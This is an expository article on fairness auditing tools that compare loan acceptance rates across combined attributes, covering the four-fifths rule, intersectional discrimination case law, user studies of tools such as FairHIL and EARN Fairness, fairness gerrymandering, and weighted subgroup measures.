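# Comparing acceptance rates across combined attributes in fairness tools

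## Acceptance rates, attributes and subgroups

A fairness tool is software for checking how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system might score loan applications, rank job applicants or estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Developers often train such systems on records of past decisions, and if the people who made those decisions decided against some groups more often, the system can reproduce the pattern. A fairness tool lets someone load a set of decisions, choose a group, and compare its rate of favorable decisions with another group's.

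Some fairness tools are programming libraries, collections of ready-made functions that data scientists call from code. Two well-known Python examples are AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Other tools have a graphical interface with menus, charts and sliders, and require no code. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Users’ Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*, reviewed six graphical tools, some of them prototypes that ran on only one public dataset. They argued that such tools open auditing to many more people and help to standardize it, since the interface can point out issues that an auditor might have skipped. They use "auditor" for any person or team, inside or outside the organization, who wants to find and understand a system's biases. In practice, designers have mostly had data scientists in mind, as Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) complained in *Towards Responsible AI*. They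 built an interface called FairHIL that is also for loan officers, who know lending but usually have little formal knowledge of AI.

### A small loan table

Suppose a bank's system has decided 1,000 loan applications. The numbers below are invented. Each cell shows how many applications the system accepted out of how many it received.

| | Citizens | Foreigners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
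| Women | 232 of 400 (58%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| All | 472 of 800 (59%) | 98 of 200 (49%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) |

An attribute is a recorded property of a person or an application, such as sex, citizenship, income or loan size. Many tools call attributes "features". An attribute is sensitive if the law forbids unequal treatment based on it or if people consider it an unfair basis for a decision. The attributes protected by law vary by country and by subject. Title VII, the employment part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, while Britain's Equality Act of 2010 also covers age, disability and sexual orientation, among others.

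A single-attribute group is everyone who shares one value of one attribute. Men, women, citizens and foreigners are the four single-attribute groups in the table, shown in the right-hand column and the bottom row. A subgroup is everyone who shares a particular combination of values on two or more attributes. The four inner cells show subgroups, such as foreign women. If the records also included age, foreign women under 30 would be another subgroup.

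The percentages are acceptance rates, meaning the number accepted divided by the number who applied. In hiring, they are called selection rates. Two common measures compare these rates between groups. The statistical parity difference is one group's acceptance rate minus that of a comparison group. It is 54 − 60, or −6 percentage points, for women against men, and 49 − 59, or −10 points, for foreigners against citizens. The impact ratio is one group's acceptance rate divided by that of a reference group, often the group with the highest rate. It is 54/60, or 0.90, for women against men, and 49/59, or about 0.83, for foreigners against citizens.

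The difference between two acceptance rates and their ratio can give quite different impressions of the same data. Rates of 2% and 4% differ by two percentage points, and so do rates of 92% and 94%, but the impact ratio is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.98 for the second. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. If a system accepts 92% of one group and 94% of another, it refuses 8% and 6%, and the ratio of the refusal rates is 6/8, or 0.75, which looks like a large disparity.

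The usual threshold for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 signals possible discrimination. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, adopted with three other federal agencies. In the loan table, women (0.90) and foreigners (0.83) both clear the threshold. Foreign women are accepted at a rate of 38%, against 60% for men of either citizenship, so their impact ratio is about 0.63, well below the threshold. Neither attribute shows this gap by itself.

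The four-fifths rule is less strict than its reputation suggests. Enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio under four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but generally not a higher one. Smaller gaps may still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. Larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines let agencies consider a longer period, or similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. The rule covers employment, so applying it to loans, as above, uses the same calculation but has no legal force.

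Its standing is now in doubt even in employment. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which calls the guidelines unconstitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action on the interpretive parts for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Title VII would remain in force, and private plaintiffs could still sue under it.

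### Discrimination against a combination

The case for comparing combinations of attributes began in employment law. In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors laid off workers at its St. Louis assembly plant on the principle of last hired, first fired. Five Black women sued. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired six more in 1970, eleven in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, for a total of 155 out of about 8,500 workers. The layoffs extended to workers hired after May 24, 1968, which included every Black woman in production. The workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378, so roughly three in four workers kept their jobs, but the janitor was the only Black woman who did.

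The trial court had ruled in 1976 that the women could sue over race or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both." It found that General Motors had been hiring women since before the Civil Rights Act, so the seniority system could not be carrying forward any past exclusion of women. The women hired before the Act were white. For the race claim, the court recommended that the plaintiffs join a separate race case against the company, which would have defeated the purpose of their suit.

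In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case to criticize the "single-axis framework", her term for thinking about discrimination one category at a time. She argued that under this framework, white women's experience sets the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's sets it for race discrimination, so Black women are protected only as far as their experience matches one or the other. Scholars now call the harm she described intersectional discrimination.

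The Eighth Circuit wrote that it did not fully agree with the trial judge's reasoning, though it upheld part of the result on other grounds. Crenshaw also cites a 1980 appeals decision that Title VII does protect Black women. The trial judge had feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination," and the designer of a fairness tool faces much the same problem, because the number of subgroups multiplies as attributes are combined.

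In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a second case in the article, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The courts would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she was left with statistics on only the Black women the court considered qualified. This comparison fitted her complaint most exactly, but it included the fewest people, too few to prove anything. The promotion of just two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the court declined to find even an initial case of disparate impact (the legal term for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on one group).

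Crenshaw argued that the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism, and that adding Black women to an existing scheme of analysis would not be enough. A tool that lets users combine race and sex addresses only the part of her argument about counting.

### Acceptance rates and error rates

Computing an acceptance rate requires only the decisions and the attributes, while computing an error rate also requires the correct decision for each case. Lenders and Calders make the same distinction between prediction bias, where a model consistently favors some groups, such as by giving more loans to men, and error bias, where a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

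For a loan, the correct decision is presumably to accept the people who would repay. The system then makes an error if it refuses someone who would have repaid (a false negative) or accepts someone who defaults (a false positive). Equalized odds is a fairness standard that requires both error rates to be the same across groups. Statistical parity requires only equal acceptance rates.

A system can have equal acceptance rates across groups but unequal error rates, or the reverse. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect system accepts exactly those people. It makes no errors, but its acceptance rates are 80% and 60%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. A cruder system might accept 50 people from each group, choosing only good payers in the first and picking at random in the second. Its acceptance rates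 are equal, but it refuses 30 of the 80 good payers in the first group and about 30 of the 60 in the second. About 20 of its loans will go bad, all of them in the second group.

People disagree about which standard matters more. Nakao and colleagues count over twenty proposed fairness measures and find little agreement on which to use. Error rates are also hard for lenders to measure. The bank in the table will eventually learn whether the 38 foreign women it accepted repay their loans, but it will probably never learn whether the other 62 would have repaid. Acceptance rates can be calculated without this information, which is one reason they are so widely used.

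### Reading a gap

Foreign women in the loan table have an acceptance rate 22 points below that of citizen men. A difference in income could produce this gap even if the bank accepted both groups at the same rate within each income band. Suppose it accepts 30% of applicants in a lower income band and 70% in a higher one. If 80 of the 100 foreign women are in the lower band, the bank accepts 24 of them and 14 of the other 20, for a total of 38. If 100 of the 400 citizen men are in the lower band, it accepts 30 of them and 210 of the other 300, for a total of 240. Both totals match the table.

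Lenders and Calders describe a measure for this situation, conditional demographic parity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who are alike on certain "resolving" attributes:

P(accepted | group A, r) − P(accepted | group B, r)

Here r is the values of the resolving attributes, in this case the income band, and each P is the acceptance rate among group members with those values. In the example, the difference is zero in both bands.

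That clears the bank only if income is a legitimate resolving attribute, which the formula cannot determine. If income predicts repayment well, most people would accept it as a reason. But it may predict repayment poorly and the bank may rely on it anyway, or foreign women may earn less because employers discriminate against them, in which case the bank is passing on the effect of that discrimination. A careless choice of r can explain away almost any gap. For instance, where people of different races live in different neighborhoods, comparing only applicants with the same zip code may remove much of the disparity being measured.

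US employment law is similarly cautious. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a Title VII plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. In 1989 the Supreme Court declined to infer discrimination at an Alaskan salmon cannery from the racial makeup of its jobs alone, and warned of the "innocent causes that may lead to statistical imbalances" in a workforce.

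The current dispute is over how much a gap in acceptance rates should count. Under the 1978 guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, broadly by showing that it measures something the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that this pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers level, and it would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The older view comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately kept out Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.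 *Griggs* seems to me too simple a model for most credit models, where nearly every input predicts something, but it does explain why a gap is worth investigating, since there may be no other way to discover a pointless barrier.

Equal acceptance rates are also unreliable evidence of fair treatment, because they cover only the people who applied. Emma DeGraffenreid told the court that she would have applied to General Motors in 1965 but for the company's discriminatory practices. She first applied in 1968, so an acceptance rate for 1965 would not have included her.

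A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, and the investigator has to decide where to look. Sex and citizenship gave four subgroups, but a real loan file has many more attributes. What does combining them reveal that single attributes miss? Many tools also have an attribute limit, the largest number of attributes a user may combine, and it is not obvious why they should. Users also need to know whether they can compare the 38% for foreign women with the figure for a subgroup of eight people, since a tool might show both as bare percentages.

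## User studies of tools that combine attributes

Employees of an Italian bank raised concerns about the limit on attributes and the bare percentages when they tried FairHIL, an interface that Nakao and colleagues built for both loan officers and data scientists. Their paper is long but reports these concerns in one sentence, so readers need to know how the study gathered them to judge how much they can support.

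### What the bank's staff asked for

The researchers began with workshops for six loan officers and six data scientists. The paper does not name the bank, but two of its authors worked at Intesa Sanpaolo. The loan officers and data scientists met separately online, for two hours in September 2020 and two more in November. Before the first session, everyone received a file of 1,000 real, anonymized loan applications with 26 attributes, including age, gender, nationality, income, loan purpose and the bank's own credit score. They then spent about an hour discussing how they would check the bank's decisions for unfairness, in whatever order they liked, while a researcher made charts on request.

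Loan officers thought mostly about individuals, and above all about whether an applicant could afford the loan. One asked why applications for a car loan and a healthcare loan should be decided differently if the applicant could afford either. Data scientists preferred to compare groups using standard metrics, and one doubted that anyone could say when two applicants are similar. Both professions wanted to see acceptance rates for each value of the attributes they considered sensitive, and both thought it unfair for an AI system to use gender or citizenship. They were less sure about age, because young applicants have short credit histories and long repayment terms are riskier for older applicants. It was the data scientists who wanted to combine several attributes and see the acceptance rate, although Nakao and colleagues list this as a requirement of both professions.

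Two loan officers interpreted the bank's treatment of non-nationals differently. One estimated that the bank rejected them about ten points more often than nationals and called the difference "not so small". The other noticed the gap too but attributed it to nationals' higher incomes and saw nothing unusual. Comparing applicants within income bands, as in the previous section, would help show whether income explains the gap, which is a reason to let users combine a sensitive attribute with a financial one.

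The workshops also help explain why FairHIL relies on percentages. The researchers had tried Sankey diagrams, which use bands of different widths to connect the values of two attributes. Participants found these too complex, especially for numerical attributes cut into ranges, and asked for simpler charts or plain numbers. In the November sessions, a researcher clicked through an early prototype while participants commented, and the team then built the version it evaluated.

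### Subgroups as cards

FairHIL displays a causal graph at the center of the screen, a diagram with a node for each attribute and arrows for the estimated influence of one attribute on another and on the loan decision. Each node contains a small bar chart of acceptance rates for that attribute's values. The user can add an attribute to a combination from its node's menu. FairHIL then shows subgroups as cards, each with its acceptance rate, number of applications and defining attribute values. The card with the lowest acceptance rate comes first, to direct attention to possible unfairness, and the user can mark a card as unfair for later discussion.

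With the invented loan table from the previous section, the first card would show foreign women at 38%, with 100 applications. Citizen women would follow at 58%, then the two groups of men at 60%. A drawback of this sorting is that a subgroup of three applicants, all refused, would appear before foreign women, even though three refusals are little evidence of how the bank treats such people.

Users of the prototype had to pick the subgroups themselves and could combine at most three attributes. Nakao and colleagues mention this limit only in a parenthesis and do not explain it. They suggest that a working system could calculate every combination automatically, but warn that this might take a lot of computing. They also suggest a filter that hides subgroups below a minimum size.

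### What sixteen of seventeen people said

Eight loan officers and nine data scientists then tried FairHIL in individual one-hour video sessions. They said what they were thinking as they used the tool, a method called think-aloud, and the researchers asked whether and how they would use each component. Afterwards, participants filled in two questionnaires, one on the tool's usefulness and one on the effort it took. The researchers did not measure whether participants completed tasks successfully because they considered fairness too subjective for that.

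All nine data scientists and seven of the eight loan officers said they would use the feature for combining attributes. One loan officer combined age, citizenship and net monthly income. As he expected, acceptance rose with income and was higher for nationals of around 40, but the 54.2% rate on the screen was lower than he had expected. He was delighted with the tool because it showed where rejections were concentrated, which would help the bank understand and avoid them. Avoiding rejections is partly a business concern, and he had combined age and citizenship, which most people consider sensitive, with income, which most lenders consider legitimate. How much the rate should have surprised him depends on the size of the subgroup, since 54.2% could mean 13 acceptances out of 24 or 130 out of 240.

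Sixteen out of seventeen is a strong result, but participants liked most of what they saw. Fifteen said they would use the component for comparing individual applications, and eleven would use a builder for custom metrics, which the paper describes as very popular. The partner bank helped recruit the participants, who gave their opinions directly to the prototype's developers, so some politeness is likely. The result still shows that both loan officers and data scientists could see a use for combining attributes, which was not obvious from the workshops.

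The paper reports that some participants had concerns about extending the feature beyond three attributes, and about how easily they could compare subgroups when FairHIL showed a percentage. It does not say how many, and it quotes none of them. The concern about "scalability" could mean that some participants wanted a fourth attribute, or that they expected the cards to become unmanageable if the tool allowed more. The study did not find that anyone drew a wrong conclusion from a percentage, or that the three-attribute limit hid a gap in the bank's data.

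It is also unclear whether participants could see how many applications were in each subgroup. The preprint's description of the cards includes this number, but the design advice near the end recommends showing it, along with allowing more attributes. The prototype may have lacked a detail that the design included, or the researchers may have wanted the number to be more prominent. If participants could see the sizes, they found subgroups hard to compare even with that help. If they could not, they may simply have noticed that something was missing. One data scientist, looking at acceptance rates by age elsewhere in the tool, said it was useful to see how many people were in each band.

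### Members of the public

The same research group had already built a tool for loan applicants with no training in lending or AI. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) describes how they designed it in workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, then tested it online with 388. *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the four fictional applications used in the workshops. In one, Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score, asked for a small loan for a used car, and the bank approved it. The bank refused an almost identical application from Jennifer Clary, which the researchers included to see how people would react to a decision that looked blatantly unfair.

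In the online study, participants judged a system trained on 1,000 decisions from Intesa Sanpaolo and could change each attribute's weight. This way of looking for unfairness differs from comparing subgroups. A pair like Benson and Clary makes possible sex discrimination easy to see, but one pair cannot show whether the system refuses women more often, or which women.

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) showed combinations of attributes to members of the public. They recruited 60 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had usable data from 58. Each person spent about 20 minutes examining a system's decisions on 1,000 loan applications from Home Credit, a public dataset. Participants could mark a decision as fair or unfair and change the weights behind it.

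In this interface, the software chose the combinations. A sorted list below a causal graph gave acceptance rates for groups of at least ten applications, and clicking on a rate showed the attribute values that the group shared. The minimum excludes the smallest groups, but a single decision still changes the rate for a group of ten by ten percentage points. More than half of the participants opened the combinations, about a third looked at similar applications, and about a quarter clicked on the causal graph.

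Taka and colleagues suggest that the clicks may indicate an interest in the fairness of groups and subgroups. Click records are better evidence of use than answers to "would you use this?", but these clicks are hard to interpret because people had to click to find out which group a rate belonged to. The researchers also did not report whether people who opened the combinations then judged applications differently.

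Before the researchers retrained the system on the participants' feedback, the impact ratio was 0.76 for gender, 0.65 for marital status and 0.46 for age, all below four-fifths. After retraining on everyone's feedback, all three ratios rose, by about 2% of their starting values on average. But the researchers calculated group measures for each of these attributes separately, so the results cannot show whether gaps between subgroups, such as young married women and older single men, widened or narrowed.

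Participants also adjusted many attributes other than the protected ones. Thirty-nine people changed the weight of car ownership, usually downward, while 28 changed the weight of gender. The 22 who adjusted income increased its weight by a large amount on average. Like the loan officers, many participants seem to have been thinking about who could afford to repay.

In a second study with 66 people, Taka and colleagues simplified the interface by removing the list of combinations, the causal graph and the graph of similar applications. The new version retrained the system after each piece of feedback and showed how fairness measures changed for gender, age and marital status, one attribute at a time. Participants could add other attributes to this display, but hardly any did. When asked how they had checked fairness, 39 mentioned the charts of accepted and rejected applications for each attribute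 value, 36 mentioned the impact ratio, and 35 said they had looked through applications and used their intuition.

Even without combinations of attributes, people found the task hard. Twenty-one comments described the interface as complex or confusing, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time. The simplification had removed all three components, including the most used, and the researchers did not test which of them had made the first version demanding. Better information about single attributes did not reliably produce better feedback either. After the researchers retrained a model on everyone's judgments of unfairness, the impact ratio for marital status improved from 0.71 to 0.75, but the ratio for age fell from 0.68 to 0.63. When they also included the changes in weights, the ratio for age fell to 0.53.

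### Thirteen votes for subgroups

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public more directly whether they cared about subgroups. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate, the steps of a process for getting people without AI training to agree on a fairness measure. The 18 participants, whose average age was 28, examined a simple model that predicted good or bad credit from the German Credit dataset, 1,000 records that fairness researchers often use as a test case.

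Participants could combine age, gender and foreign-worker status. The researchers had reduced each to two values, with age split at 25, so all three attributes together gave at most eight subgroups. For any combination, the interface showed the largest difference between subgroups and highlighted the best-treated and the worst-treated. Because some subgroups might be small, the researchers trained and tested the model on several splits of the data to have enough test cases for subgroup analysis.

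After an hour with the tool, each participant ranked their three preferred measures from a list of eight. They also said whether they would apply group measures to groups defined by a single attribute or to subgroups defined by several. Thirteen chose subgroups, four chose single-attribute groups and one said it depended on the context. One participant who chose subgroups compared the choice to moving from a macro to a micro scale, since people who share several attributes have more in common. Another, who chose single-attribute groups, argued that to check gender equality one should look only at men and women, without interference from other factors.

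That objection is mistaken about single-attribute rates, which still reflect the other factors. The acceptance rate for women, for example, averages over women of every age, income and nationality. Another participant recognized this and complained that without further division, people with different types of job would be "mixed together".

Seven of the 18 participants ranked conditional statistical parity first (the previous section called it conditional demographic parity). In this study, it compared groups among people with the same job, savings, employment or credit history. This also requires combining attributes, but here the first attribute defines the groups and the second makes the comparison fairer. One participant raised the usual difficulty that age could itself influence credit history and employment. No one ranked statistical parity first, which is the plain comparison of acceptance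 rates that FairHIL's cards support.

Participants also set the largest difference they would tolerate, which averaged 9.3 percentage points between groups and 13.0 between subgroups. Luo and colleagues describe this as a tendency to be more lenient with subgroups, and quote a participant who thought that considering more factors should allow more leeway. But seven people allowed a larger difference for subgroups, while ten, including the participant quoted, gave the same figure for both, and one was stricter with subgroups.

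Using the same maximum gap for groups and subgroups sets a stricter standard for subgroups. A group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of the rates of the subgroups inside it, so the largest gap between subgroups is always at least as large as the largest gap between groups. In the loan table, the gap is 6 points by sex and 10 by citizenship, but 22 when the two are combined. Someone who tolerates a 10-point gap would accept the bank's record on each attribute but reject it on the combination. Some leniency toward subgroups is therefore reasonable, especially for small ones, whose rates vary more by chance. The reported explanations mention only the number of factors.

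In a second session, all but one of the participants met in three teams to agree on a measure. One team relied mostly on majority vote, another insisted on unanimity, and the third debated. All three chose conditional statistical parity for subgroups and at least one measure of fairness to individuals. Two teams put subgroups first and kept the individual measures as a backup. A member of one of these teams proposed that the bank routinely check subgroups and use an individual test to reconsider anyone who complained. The third team put the individual measures first and agreed that the subgroup check should combine at least age and gender.

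Not all participants thought equalizing subgroups was fair. One imagined a man and a woman with the same income and credit score, and objected that she might get the loan ahead of him because the bank had to raise its acceptance rate for women. This is a serious objection to forcing equal acceptance rates, but a much weaker one to comparing them.

### Letting people write their own criteria

In EARN Fairness, the researchers decided which attributes could define a subgroup. Two later studies of credit decisions, both using the German Credit data, gave participants more freedom.

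Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, held individual sessions with 26 people who had no AI expertise. Only two of the dataset's 20 attributes, age and gender, were legally protected. Participants selected and ranked the attributes that mattered to them, matched these to fairness measures and decided how much unfairness to allow. They considered many legally unprotected attributes, used different measures for different attributes and often wanted to design their own measures. Their thresholds were generally stricter than those experts use. A fixed menu of race, sex and age therefore looks too narrow for what many people want to examine, though the study does not show how many attributes they would combine at once.

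The prototype in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) let participants combine attributes. Eighteen people, 12 of whom had previously been approved for a loan, first described fairness in their own words and then turned their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. They could select one or more of the model's attributes, divide the values into protected and unprotected groups, choose a measure and set a threshold. They could also join several criteria, for example by requiring all of them to hold or by using one as a fallback for another.

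A further module let participants define the group whose rate they wanted, using conditions connected by "and" or "or". One participant asked for the following probability:

P(predicted good credit | actually good credit, foreign worker, past delays in repayment)

This is the share of creditworthy foreign workers with past late payments whom the model correctly classifies as good credit. The formula combines two attributes with the correct answer, so it concerns errors rather than acceptance rates. Someone might reasonably suspect that the model penalizes late payments less when the applicant is local. That concern is more specific than one about "foreigners" or even "foreign women", and a list of protected attributes would not have suggested it.

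Sessions lasted about 95 minutes on average. A researcher explained eight existing measures to the participants and helped them structure their ideas. When the prototype could not express a criterion, the researchers programmed it during the session. The study is good evidence that people without technical training can think of meaningful combinations with an expert's help, which a loan applicant using a website at home would not have.

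### Specialists

FairHIL relied on users to choose subgroups, which works well only if they already suspect which combinations matter. Divisi, a tool by Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), uses a subgroup search to propose combinations, which data scientists can re-rank and refine. In a think-aloud study with 13 data scientists, the tool helped participants notice surprising patterns in how attributes interact and encouraged them to explore more thoroughly. A pattern that surprises a participant may still be an accident of the data.

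Professional auditors seem to accept that combinations of attributes matter. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) found that auditors intended to carry out intersectional analysis but could show few cases of it. Luo and colleagues, summarizing expert practice, similarly report that AI specialists often limit an assessment to a single protected attribute such as gender. The auditors' tools may have little to do with this shortfall. If a client never recorded race, an auditor cannot combine it with other attributes, however many the software allows.

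### What people say and what they find

Interviews and think-aloud sessions are good for finding needs and misunderstandings that designers had not anticipated. Five of the eight loan officers who tried FairHIL had trouble with the term "target", the outcome that a model predicts, and four had trouble with "sensitive features". They often took both terms to mean any attribute that mattered to the decision. Even a sample this small is useful, because a label that four of eight loan officers misunderstand needs work, whatever the exact proportion among loan officers in general.

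Estimating how common an opinion is requires more participants and a better way of choosing them. FairHIL's participants came from one bank, and those in EARN Fairness responded to advertisements on public and university social media. The 13 who preferred subgroups also made that choice just after getting an explanation of subgroup fairness from a researcher's tool. Their answers therefore don't show that about 70% of the public wants banks to compare subgroups.

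People may also like combining attributes without being good at finding discrimination. They might miss an important gap, or believe in one that would disappear with another month of applications. To measure how well people find discrimination, researchers would need data in which they knew the right answer. They could construct a loan file with a hidden gap like the one in the previous section, and add some small subgroups whose low rates are due to chance. They could then randomly assign people to versions of a tool with different attribute limits, or with and without subgroup sizes, and count how many found the real gap and how many reported a false one.

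None of the loan studies made a controlled comparison of interfaces with and without combined attributes. The two experiments by Taka and colleagues come closest, since the first interface had combinations and the second did not. But the researchers also changed the training data, the number of applications shown and the feedback participants received, so any difference in results could have several causes.

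## Gaps that single attributes hide

The user studies found that people want to combine attributes, but did not establish whether they would discover anything by doing so. A combination can have a large gap even when no single attribute does, which simple arithmetic can prove. Audits of face-analysis software and of language models that screen résumés give some idea of how often this happens in practice.

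### Equal rates on every attribute

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of four subgroups and decides them as follows.

| | Nationals | Foreigners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Women | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Every single-attribute rate is 60%, so the impact ratio is 1 for both sex and citizenship. But the lowest subgroup rate is half the highest, an impact ratio of 0.5. The bank prefers women among nationals and men among foreigners, and the two preferences cancel out in the totals. In the loan table at the start, women and foreigners each had a somewhat lower rate, which might have led an auditor to look further, but the totals here give no reason to do so.

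Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In their example, a system accepts every Black man and white woman, and nobody else. If the four subgroups are equal in size, it accepts 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, but no Black women.

Fairness gerrymandering can be deliberate, but a bank could also do it by accident while trying to improve its figures. In the original loan table, the bank accepted 49% of foreigners and 59% of citizens. It could close that gap by accepting 80 foreign men instead of 60, and no more foreign women. It would then accept 59% of both foreigners and citizens. It would accept 54% of women and 64% of men, a ratio of 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But it would still accept only 38% of foreign women, compared with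 80% of foreign men. Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data without anyone intending them.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the subgroup

To check many subgroups at once, Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population:

share of applicants in the subgroup × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate|

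A system meets the standard if this product stays below a chosen limit for every subgroup on the list. In the four-subgroup example, each subgroup makes up a quarter of the applicants and its acceptance rate is 20 points from the overall rate, so the product is 0.05. In the loan table, foreign women make up a tenth of the applicants and their rate is 19 points below the overall rate of 57%, so the product is 0.019. This means that for every 1,000 applicants, the bank would have to accept 19 more foreign women to bring their rate up to 57%.

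Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, proved that the subgroup with the largest weighted gap is also the one whose share of accepted applicants differs most from its share of refused applicants. Foreign women are 6.7% of the applicants the bank accepted and 14.4% of those it refused. This is the largest difference in the loan table, so foreign women rank first on both measures, though narrowly. The weighted gap is 0.016 for all foreigners and 0.015 for all women, even though women's acceptance rate is only three percentage points below the overall rate.

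The weighting makes it easy to overlook a small subgroup. If the bank refused all eight applicants from some subgroup, their weighted gap would be under 0.005, less than a third of the figure for women. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) objects that this lowers the standard for the people who most need its protection. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, however badly the system treats it. The subgroup might also be much larger in the population than in the data, since disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented.

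Weighting gaps by group size could give developers a reason to leave small groups out of their data. Suppose a model is accurate for 15% of one group and 85% of people overall. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the group is 20%, the gap rises to 0.14, although the model has not become any worse. Collecting that data would therefore make it harder to meet a limit on the weighted gap.

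Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the subgroup's share of the population because acceptance rates for small subgroups are unreliable. A rate based on three people can easily be wrong by 30 points or more, and a tool that compares thousands of subgroups will find many such rates. The weighting shrinks these errors along with the gaps. Kearns and colleagues prove that an auditor with enough data can estimate all the weighted gaps accurately at once, and that the amount of data needed does not depend on the size of the smallest subgroup. No such guarantee is possible for the unweighted gaps, because some subgroups may have no members in the data.

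The weighted measure works well for finding the gaps that affect the most people, but it is poorly suited to certifying a system as fair, because a small subgroup can pass no matter how its members are treated. Němeček and colleagues accept that neglecting small subgroups is a failing, but argue that it is still worth checking subgroups that have enough data. Himmelreich and colleagues would hold every group to the same standard and use statistical tests to account for uncertainty, which is also difficult when a subgroup is tiny.

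### What single-attribute rates can rule out

If a tool reports only single-attribute rates, a user can sometimes work out limits on the subgroup rates, but these limits are fairly narrow for large subgroups and very wide for small ones. In the loan table, 200 foreigners applied, 100 of them women, and the bank accepted 98. The totals would be the same whether it accepted none of the foreign women or 98 of them, so their rate could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The rate for citizen women, who make up most of the women, must lie between 43% and 67.5%.

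Narrower limits require assumptions about how the attributes are related. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, found conditions under which single-attribute rates determine the subgroup gap exactly. The attributes must be statistically independent of each other in the whole population, and also among the people who receive each decision. For acceptance rates alone, it is enough if they are independent among all applicants and among accepted applicants. The rate for foreign women is then

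rate for women × rate for foreigners ÷ overall rate = 0.54 × 0.49 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 46%

Under these conditions, impact ratios multiply. The loan table's ratios of 0.90 for sex and 0.83 for citizenship would give foreign women a ratio of 0.75 against citizen men. Two attributes that each clear the four-fifths threshold can therefore produce a subgroup that fails it, even if the bank applies no extra penalty to the combination. Five attributes with a ratio of 0.9 each would give 0.59. The actual ratio for foreign women is 0.63, which is lower than the 0.75 expected from the two separate disadvantages.

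The four-subgroup example violates the condition that sex and citizenship be independent among accepted applicants. They are independent among all 400 applicants, but two thirds of the accepted women are nationals and two thirds of the accepted men are foreigners. Multiplying the single-attribute ratios gives 1, while the actual subgroup ratio is 0.5.

Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet their conditions. For a yes-or-no decision, the full version requires the attributes to be independent among the accepted, among the refused and among everyone together. Two attributes that are both related to the decision cannot meet all three requirements, so at most one attribute can have a gap in acceptance rates.

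They also derive looser bounds that need no independence but cover only a chosen share of comparisons between people, 90% in their experiments. They tested these bounds on a model that predicted poverty, using 1990 US census records for about 2.5 million people and various sets of eight protected attributes. The bounds were far above the true gaps, and they concede that the bounds are "not very effective". Adding up the single-attribute gaps (on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying ratios becomes addition) came reasonably close to the largest subgroup gap in the census data. On artificial data in which the single-attribute gaps averaged out, the sum was close to zero and useless.

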